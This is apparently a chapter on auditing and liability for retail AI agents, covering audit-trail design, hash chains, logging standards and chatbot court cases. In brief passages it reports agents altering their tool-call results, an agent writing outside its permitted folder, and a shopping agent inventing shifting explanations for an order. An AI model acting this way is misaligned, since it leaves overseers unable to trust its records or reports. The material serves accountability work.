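An early correction limits how much longer a customer relies on a wrong delivery date, though it can't undo what she has already done because of that date. She may have thrown out her old kettle or passed up a sale at another shop. If the retailer writes to her on day 44, she learns of the delay 26 days before the kettle is due at her home and can still buy one elsewhere. If it waits until she asks, she may lose most of that time.

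The retailer should write to all 60 customers, including those who haven't complained. The message should give the new date and let each customer choose between waiting, a different kettle and a refund. The date has to come from the supplier's confirmation, because a second false promise would be worse than saying the date is still uncertain. Some customers will cancel orders they might otherwise have kept, which gives the sales department a reason to delay the message. The retailer should therefore decide, before any error occurs, who will send such messages.

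## Records that show what an agent did and why

When customers complain about the missing kettles on day 44, the retailer knows that the delivery date was wrong, but not where the date came from. To find out, it needs an audit trail, a record that lets someone else reconstruct what the agent saw, did and was allowed to do. That person may be an accountant or the supplier's lawyer, with no experience of the system and no reason to trust the people who run it.

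### What a record should contain

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that traditional logs typically contain only the event, such as "payment executed", without the request or approval behind it. A fuller record of the late kettle order might look like this.

| Question | Entry for the kettle order |
|---|---|
| Which record is this? | Number 371, day 27, 09:14 |
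| What did the agent see? | Stock of 280 (warehouse system), sales of 20 a day (forecast), lead time of 14 days (record 118) |
| Which versions were in force? | The model's exact version, instructions 12, company rules 31 |
| What did the agent propose? | 400 kettles at $20 each |
| Which checks ran? | Below the $12,000 cap: passed. Approved supplier: passed |
| Who approved it? | The purchasing manager at 10:02, with a copy of the screen she saw |
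| What changed? | The order went out, and the stock system now expects delivery on day 41 |
| What did the company tell anyone? | The full text of the order emailed to the supplier |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight similar fields. It records the proposed action separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can tell a bad proposal from a fault in the tool that carried it out. The version numbers show whether the retailer has changed anything relevant since the error. The copy of the manager's screen shows whether she could have noticed the problem.

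### Tracing the late kettles

Four records are enough to explain the broken promise. Suppose the supplier's email arrived three days before the retailer should have reordered.

| Day | Record | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 118 | The supplier's email | A lead time of 14 days, replacing 35 |
| 0 | 164 | Stock of 820, lead time from record 118 | No order |
| 27 | 371 | Stock of 280, lead time from record 118 | An order for 400 kettles, due on day 41 |
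| 41 | 590 | Delivery date from record 371 | A promise of delivery by Friday |

The investigator starts with the customer's complaint and finds the promise in record 590. The promised date came from the order in record 371, which used the lead time in record 118. Record 118 links to the stored email, which gives the lead time as 41 days, so the agent misread it. The investigator then follows the links forwards from record 118 to find the 60 customers the retailer has to write to.

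Record 164 is easy to leave out. The order was late because the agent did nothing on day 0, and a log that covers only changes has no entry for that day. The retailer therefore has to record the daily stock check even when it leads to no order.

The investigator can't trace the error to its source if record 371 contains only "lead time: 14 days" and not where the number came from. The investigator would see correct arithmetic and an approved order. The 14 could be the agent's misreading, an employee's typing error or a promise the supplier broke, and the retailer might well blame the supplier. Keeping only the agent's summary of the email would cause the same problem, because the summary would contain the misreading.

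### Shared trace identifiers

One customer request can leave entries in the chat software, the order database, the payment system and the courier's system. A trace identifier is a number that each system attaches to its entries for the same request, so an investigator can find them all with one search.

In the design by Kühlewind and Birkholz, each party records its own part, and every request includes the identifier. Each entry also names the event that led to it, the agent that acted and the person it acted for. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user, a booking agency and an airline each had an agent involved. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

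The design also records each change to an agent's permissions. If an employee raises the refund cap before a sale, an auditor can later work out which cap applied at any minute.

A trace identifier usually covers a single job. The four kettle records come from four jobs over more than six weeks, so they would have four different identifiers. Only the source fields, such as "lead time from record 118", connect them.

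### Append-only storage and hash chains

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone can change it without being noticed. Append-only storage lets software add entries but not alter or delete them. If an employee corrects a lead time, the correction becomes a new entry and the original entry stays.

The agent shouldn't be able to write to the log either. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026).

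A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a text. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a chain, each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint. The invented fingerprints below are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
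|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead time set to 14 days | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Order for 400 kettles | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | Promise of delivery by Friday | b093 | 4fa8 |

Suppose an employee later changes entry 1 to 41 days to hide the mistake. Its fingerprint becomes, say, d25a, which no longer matches the 7c1e recorded in entry 2. He could recalculate entries 2 and 3 to match, but that would change the last fingerprint from 4fa8. The retailer therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere he can't change it, such as with its auditor.

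Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten places in a simulated log. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. Storing fingerprints for each batch of 100 entries made those changes detectable too. To detect a complete second version of the log, they also had to publish a fingerprint outside the company, and they used a public blockchain for this. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain becomes useful when companies in a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone to hold the evidence.

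An intact chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the retailer stored the outside copy of the fingerprint, but the entries themselves can still be wrong. The retailer's first entry, for example, contains the wrong lead time, and the chain would preserve that error.

A chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recording software leaves no entry. Hua and colleagues tested a related case, in which an agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder and the company running the agent deleted the entry before publishing any fingerprints. The remaining log still passed every check. The deletion was obvious when the user had received a signed fingerprint after each action. A retailer's customers and suppliers hold similar evidence in the messages they received.

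### The state of logging standards

No standard for agents' audit trails is finished, although several groups are working on one. Two proposals are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the current version of their draft in September 2026. They suggest recording conversations in the format from another draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026).

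*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives the most concrete list of fields. Twelve are mandatory, including the agent's version, the action, its outcome and the previous entry's fingerprint. One field states whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action. An agent's refusals and escalations need an entry written beforehand, because a log written afterwards can't prove that a check stopped anything.

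In Sharif's draft, however, the model's name and the hash of the agent's input are both optional. A log could therefore follow the draft without showing which model misread the supplier's email. Even if the log included the hash, the retailer would need to keep the email, because nobody can recover a text from its hash.

Software teams already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives monitoring data common names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover model calls and agents' steps. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that these conventions were still in development on 21 August 2026 and had no official release. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that monitoring tools of this kind suit debugging better than disputes, because they rely on the company keeping the log to be honest.

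A broader international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems in general. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and a related European standard was at an earlier stage. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. That draft required entries for normal operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention, including failed operations and retries. It did not prescribe a fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still find their logs hard to combine. For now, a retailer has to choose its own fields and agree on shared identifiers with each partner.

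### An explanation is not a record of the cause

In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith posted a screenshot of a conversation with his shopping agent about an order of 72 eggs. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart that Smith checked out, Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. When Smith asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent said it had added the eggs for no reason.

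This anecdote rests on one screenshot, but it shows why an agent's explanation is weak evidence. The agent gave a new account each time Smith challenged it, and nothing suggests that it had access to whatever caused the order. The PocketOS "confession" had the same weakness. A good log would have contained the photo, the list of items the agent extracted from it and the request that added the eggs. These records could show whether the eggs first appeared when the agent read the photo or when it filled the cart, though not why the model added them.

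Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text is written before the action, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still leave out what influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

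These are older models, and the hints were easy to use without written reasoning. When METR used harder hints later in 2025, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. Written reasoning therefore seems more informative when the model needs it to work out the answer. An agent can probably read a lead time from an email without written reasoning, so its reasoning may not show that it used the email.

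Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers may forbid logging it. A retailer that is allowed to keep the reasoning could store it in a separate field and use it for ideas about what went wrong.

The retailer can test such an idea by experiment. Suppose the supplier also asks in the email for payment within 14 days. The retailer could run the email agent 20 times on the original text and 20 times on the text without the payment line. If the agent records a lead time of 14 days in eight of the original runs and in none of the others, the payment line is very likely the cause. The retailer could then change the form so that the agent must enter the lead time and the payment term separately. To run this experiment, the retailer needs the original email, the exact instructions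 and the same model version, which the provider may later withdraw.

### Turning logs into claims that code can check

Even a complete log is of limited use if only an expert can tell whether it contains a violation. Hua and colleagues propose that agent providers turn their rules into tests that ordinary code can run on the log, so the same log always produces the same result. A test might check that the customer had approved each refund before the agent paid it.

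The provider puts down a deposit and publishes a fingerprint of each test, so that it can't change the test later. A user who suspects a violation files a claim, and an independent verifier runs the test. If the log contains a violation, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit. The provider has three days to produce a log that matches the stored fingerprints. If it doesn't, the user also wins, so a provider can't defeat a claim by losing the evidence.

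The team used the airline and retail tasks from tau3-bench to see how many violations such tests would find. Three language models labelled whether the agent had broken a rule in each run, and the team used the majority label. The first version of the tests used the records the benchmark already kept. For the second, the team added a tool the agent used to ask the customer for permission, and the software stored the customer's answer with the exact action it covered.

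| Agent's model | Runs with a violation | Found in the original records | Found with permission records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 of 164 | 20 (16%) | 77 (63%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 of 163 | 29 (19%) | 87 (58%) |

Permission was hard to check in the original records because customers gave it in ordinary conversation. If a customer writes "yes, go ahead" after the agent has described two possible refunds, code can't determine which one she approved. A permission record contains the order, the item and the amount, so code can compare them with the payment. The button in the invented retailer's refund check would produce this kind of record.

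The tests raised one false alarm in the 53 runs without a violation. Most of the violations they still missed depended on whether the agent had given the customer information that came from neither the customer nor the tools. Checking that requires software that can interpret the conversation.

The violation counts are high partly because both models are small and because even minor violations counted. Two people checked 30 of the runs and agreed with the models' majority on 27, but some of that agreement was likely chance, since most runs contained a violation. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often a company's own agent would break rules. The increase in detection is more useful, although it comes from a benchmark where the researchers could add whatever records they needed. The design also assumes that the provider has correctly connected the recording software to every tool.

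### Storage and search

Recording takes little time or storage. In tests by Hua and colleagues, it added less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, even with a signed fingerprint for the user each time. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. If each of the retailer's 1,000 daily cases had ten events, the records would take up about 5 megabytes a day.

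Transcripts take up more space because the software sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose the instructions take up 20 kilobytes, each of ten steps adds 2 kilobytes, and the agent handles 1,000 cases a day. Saving the full input at every step takes 310 kilobytes per case, or 310 megabytes a day. Saving the instructions once per version and each new piece of text once takes about 20 megabytes a day. Either amount is cheap to store, but the smaller log is easier to search.

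Clearly labelled fields also make records easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the safety check that had examined a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, so a real investigation may not go as smoothly.

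### Personal data and retention

A customer-service transcript may contain a customer's name, address and reason for needing an order urgently. Copying the transcript into a log that nobody can change makes it hard to delete. The usual solution is to put only a fingerprint of the text in the permanent log and keep the text elsewhere, where the retailer can delete it. Sharif provides for a "tombstone", an entry that replaces deleted content without breaking the chain of entries.

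A fingerprint alone doesn't always hide the data, because a computer can calculate the fingerprint of every possible phone number and look for a match. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, keeping that value secret, and deleting it along with the text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But anyone who obtains the key for the whole batch can calculate the others from it. A company can make the events in a batch unreadable by destroying that key, but it is unclear whether this counts as deletion under data protection law.

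Trace identifiers create a different privacy problem. If the retailer, the payment company and the courier all see the same identifier, they can link a customer's activities across their systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each outside service when the services don't need to match records themselves.

Deleting all records after a fixed period is simple, but it can remove the evidence for a number that is still in use. The supplier's email was 47 days old when the first customer complained. A 30-day limit would have erased it while the ordering agent was still using the lead time. The retailer should keep the email until the lead time is no longer in use and complaints about the last order that used it are unlikely. It can delete the transcript of a simple delivery question much sooner. Legal requirements for keeping logs are a separate matter.

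### When several companies hold the records

The retailer has the purchase order and a record of the promise made to the customer. The supplier has its copy of the email and the order confirmation. If the retailer rents its agent, the software vendor may hold the instructions, the model version and the transcripts. Each company can see only part of what happened, and a company that made a mistake may have little reason to share its records.

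Comparing separate copies of a record can reveal that someone has changed one. If the supplier's copy of the email gives 41 days and the retailer's stored copy gives 14, one of them has been altered. For the same reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as they received it, not as the agent reported it. They acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to keep records or if all the companies involved collude.

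The retailer can't make a supplier keep detailed logs, but it can ask for written confirmations that repeat the order number and the delivery date. It has more influence over its software vendor, at least before it signs the contract. The contract should give the retailer its own copy of the records in a format it can search, because the vendor may delete them, go out of business or end up on the other side of a dispute.

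## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

An audit trail can show that the retailer's agent misread the supplier's email, but who pays for the late kettles depends on the law and the retailer's contracts. Only a few courts have ruled on what a company's chatbot told a customer, and the best-known ruling came from a small-claims tribunal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply, which said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within a week, but Air Canada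 refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's summary, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. He called the argument remarkable, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

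Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 (Canadian) in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision's figures contain two addition errors of $10 each, which left Moffatt $20 short.

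The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline didn't explain its main argument, and it relied on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so he didn't have to decide whether a company that had tested and monitored its chatbot would also have lost.

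### Later cases

In May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, took a stricter view. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot falsely described its two managing doctors as medical specialists. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate text from the website, and that users know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected all three arguments. It treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial acts, so the company's care in setting up the chatbot made no difference. It added that the company would have lost even under a test of reasonable care, because it should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

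After the association's first letter, the company had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as proof that the company could control its chatbot. Each further violation can cost the company up to €250,000. The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. That question matters to any retailer whose customers try to talk its agent into discounts. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judgment was not yet final in June and that the court had allowed an appeal.

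In December 2025, a Chinese provider won a case over its general-purpose chatbot, which had invented a university campus and then promised the user 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider, which had not used the chatbot to make such commitments (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, 2026). The court also found that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, and that the provider had warned him about errors and taken the industry's usual precautions. He had not shown any harm, since the false information had not affected his later decisions (Sixth Tone, *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*).

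This ruling probably offers a retailer little protection, because a retailer's agent answers questions about the retailer's own goods, unlike a general chatbot, which gets questions about everything. A company that sends customers to its agent and gives the agent a refund tool can hardly claim that it never meant the agent to speak for the company.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

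American customers may also rely on apparent authority, which arises when a company's conduct gives outsiders good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that an agent can cause legal trouble without promising anything. If a customer uses the chat to dispute a payment and the agent doesn't pass the message on, the company may miss a legal deadline.

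Many disputes never reach a judge. A BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car for $27,162.79, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC asked about it, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. When the support bot of the coding company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, a founder publicly corrected it (PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*). *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who got a code for an 80% discount from a shop's chatbot. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the customer's deposit. A court might well have supported the owner, because it is harder to argue that a customer reasonably relied on such a large discount.

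### When an agent's order binds the buyer

In the United States, an order can bind a company even if no employee has seen it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company it is meant to bind. Both laws treat the software as the company's tool.

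Suppose the invented retailer's agent orders 4,000 kettles at $20 instead of 400, and the supplier accepts. The retailer then probably owes $80,000 instead of $8,000. American contract law sometimes releases a party that made a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. A supplier that has always received orders for 400 perhaps should have questioned an order for 4,000, but not one for 600. The retailer's position would be weaker if the agent had instead paid a high price within its programmed tolerance, as in Zhang's commodity spike example, because the retailer chose the tolerance.

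In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's highest court held that trades made by computer programs were binding even though a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had caused the programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had reversed the trades the next day. Under Singapore's common law, one side's mistake voids a contract only if the other side actually knew of it. Because programs have no knowledge, the judges looked at what the other side's programmer had known, and he had not known that anyone was trading by mistake.

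That test suits a fixed program, whose output follows from the code. It is less useful for a language model, because nobody decides in advance how the model will respond to a strange order. If the retailer's agent sends an order for 4,000 kettles and the supplier's agent accepts it, nobody on either side may have had a chance to notice the mistake. The companies can avoid the problem by agreeing that an unusually large order is binding only after a named buyer confirms it.

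*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing. American electronic-transactions law lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with a company's software, but it was not written for errors made by their own software. European and British shoppers are better off because they can return most goods they buy online within 14 days for any reason. For larger sums, a signed mandate such as AP2's would at least show what the customer had authorized.

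### Who bears the loss

The customer can usually claim from the retailer, whoever caused the error. The retailer then has to recover the money from someone else. For the late kettles, this would depend largely on what went wrong.

| Cause of the wrong lead time | Who would probably bear the retailer's loss |
|---|---|
| The supplier wrote 14 days by mistake | The supplier, if it had committed to the date |
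| The agent misread a correct email | The retailer, unless its software contract covers such errors |
| The software vendor changed the model without notice | The vendor, up to the limit in the contract |
| An employee had switched off the range check | The retailer |

Software contracts often set low limits on the vendor's liability. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by Foley, an American law firm that advises manufacturers, explains that standard contracts typically cap it at the fees paid. Many also exclude consequential losses. These can include surplus stock, urgent freight and lost production, which are the losses an ordering agent is most likely to cause.

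Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for its ordering agent, and a faulty update spoils 250 purchase orders over five days, losing $2,400 on each, or $600,000 in total. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the retailer bears at least $540,000 of the loss, and an exclusion of consequential losses could leave it with nearly all of it. The vendor may be no better protected, since its contract with the model developer may contain similar limits. The loss therefore tends to stay with the retailer, which can limit what the agent may do but usually can't change the model.

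Foley recommends negotiating higher caps and exceptions to the exclusions. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power for that, but some other terms are less of a burden on the vendor. The contract can state the limits of the agent's authority, so that the vendor is responsible if its software exceeds them. It can also require the vendor to provide a way to stop the agent and to hand over the decision logs, which the retailer may need to prove what caused a loss.

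Authority limits also belong in contracts with suppliers. If the retailer has told its supplier that orders above $12,000 need a buyer's confirmation, the order for 4,000 kettles does not bind the retailer. If the supplier ships the kettles anyway, it does so at its own risk. A written limit addresses Zhang's concern about small suppliers, because they would know in advance which orders they can trust.

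An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, for example if a customer sues the retailer over the vendor's software. It is worth only as much as the vendor can pay, but insurance can help. In May 2025, according to PYMNTS, Lloyd's of London began offering policies through a startup called Armilla that cover claims by customers and others harmed by a faulty AI product. By that description, a policy would help if customers sued over false delivery dates, but not with the 3,600 surplus kettles, which are the retailer's own loss.

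### What the law requires of oversight

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply only to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, assessing a person's credit and deciding who receives public benefits. It does not list ordering stock or answering questions about deliveries, so most purchasing and support agents are not high-risk. An agent could be high-risk if it manages staff or assesses whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments. Andon Market's agent interviewed applicants and recommended a dismissal, which would probably make it high-risk if the shop were in Europe.

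Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies involved must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of the danger of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop may be enough. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

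Article 50 affects far more retailers. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A retailer that develops its own agent counts as the provider. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally bars a company from leaving a decision entirely to software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person contest it and have a human intervene. Refusing a $60 refund will rarely be significant enough, although this is arguable when the customer has a legal right to the money. Refusing credit more clearly qualifies.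 A company can't avoid the rule by having a reviewer approve everything by reflex, because regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule in 2025 but kept the right to human intervention. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also don't cover ordinary refunds. They apply to lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and companies must follow them from 1 January 2027.

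Some newer laws help customers who are stuck with a chatbot reach a person. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect these customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Since June 2026, people in the EU who buy financial services online have had a right to human help before they sign.

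One employee would struggle to meet the 15-minute limit. If ten customers an hour ask for a person and each takes five minutes on average, about half of them would wait longer than 15 minutes, under the same assumptions as the reviewer's queue. With a second employee, fewer than one in 100 would.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, including those they get from others (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

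*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's competition authority, the CMA, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. They should test the agent before use, check its work regularly and fix problems quickly, especially if it deals with many people. Someone with suitable experience should review its refund conversations and check that it applies the right time limits and amounts. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*), but companies that break the underlying consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

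Singapore's framework applies to any organization that deploys agents, including purchasing agents that never deal with customers, while the CMA's document covers only dealings with consumers. The CMA asks for "a human in the loop", but its examples describe people who regularly review past conversations. If the retailer instead had a person approve every refund, it would have to pay for 25 hours of reviews a day. The CMA doesn't set an acceptable error rate or say how many conversations to review, so the retailer has to choose a sample size itself.

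### When each loss is small

Liability encourages a company to prevent an error only if the error costs the company money. If a retailer's agent pays a $60 refund by mistake, the retailer loses $60 and the loss appears in its accounts, but if the agent wrongly refuses the refund, the retailer keeps the money and the customer may be the only one who notices.

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses six $60 refunds a day, and one customer in ten complains and gets her refund, which also takes up $10 of staff time. The retailer keeps $360 a day that it owes and spends an average of $42 on complaints, so it gains $318 a day, or about $116,000 a year. Damages like those Moffatt received only make up the customer's loss. To remove the gain, the retailer would have to pay each customer who complains roughly ten times what she lost.

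The same imbalance can lead a company to misjudge its reviewers. Reviewers who refuse more correct refunds than wrong ones, as in the earlier example, cause more errors but still lower the retailer's refund bill.

Few customers will sue over $60. Moffatt waited about 15 months for a decision, and would have found the case much harder to prove without a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. In the United States, many companies' terms also require customers to bring claims individually, in private arbitration. Bad publicity can work faster, as it did with the BMW dealer, but journalists are less likely to cover a dispute over a kettle.

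Consumer associations and regulators can act when individual customers don't. The association in the German case did not need to find a patient who had lost money. If the retailer had a turnover of $100 million, the highest CMA fine would be $10 million. A 1.2% chance of that fine each year would have an expected cost of $120,000, more than the $116,000. But most fines are likely to be far below the maximum, and an authority has to learn of the problem first. These figures are invented, and it is unclear how much liability changes companies' oversight of agents.

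A retailer's legal incentive to prevent errors also depends on how courts treat careful companies. Under the approach in Hamm, the retailer answers for every false statement, so it benefits from each error it prevents. The approach in Hangzhou protects it once it has taken the industry's usual precautions, which leaves it little legal reason to do more. Both approaches depend on someone bringing a case, but a regulator could find errors that nobody had complained about by asking the retailer to check a random sample of the refunds its agent refused.
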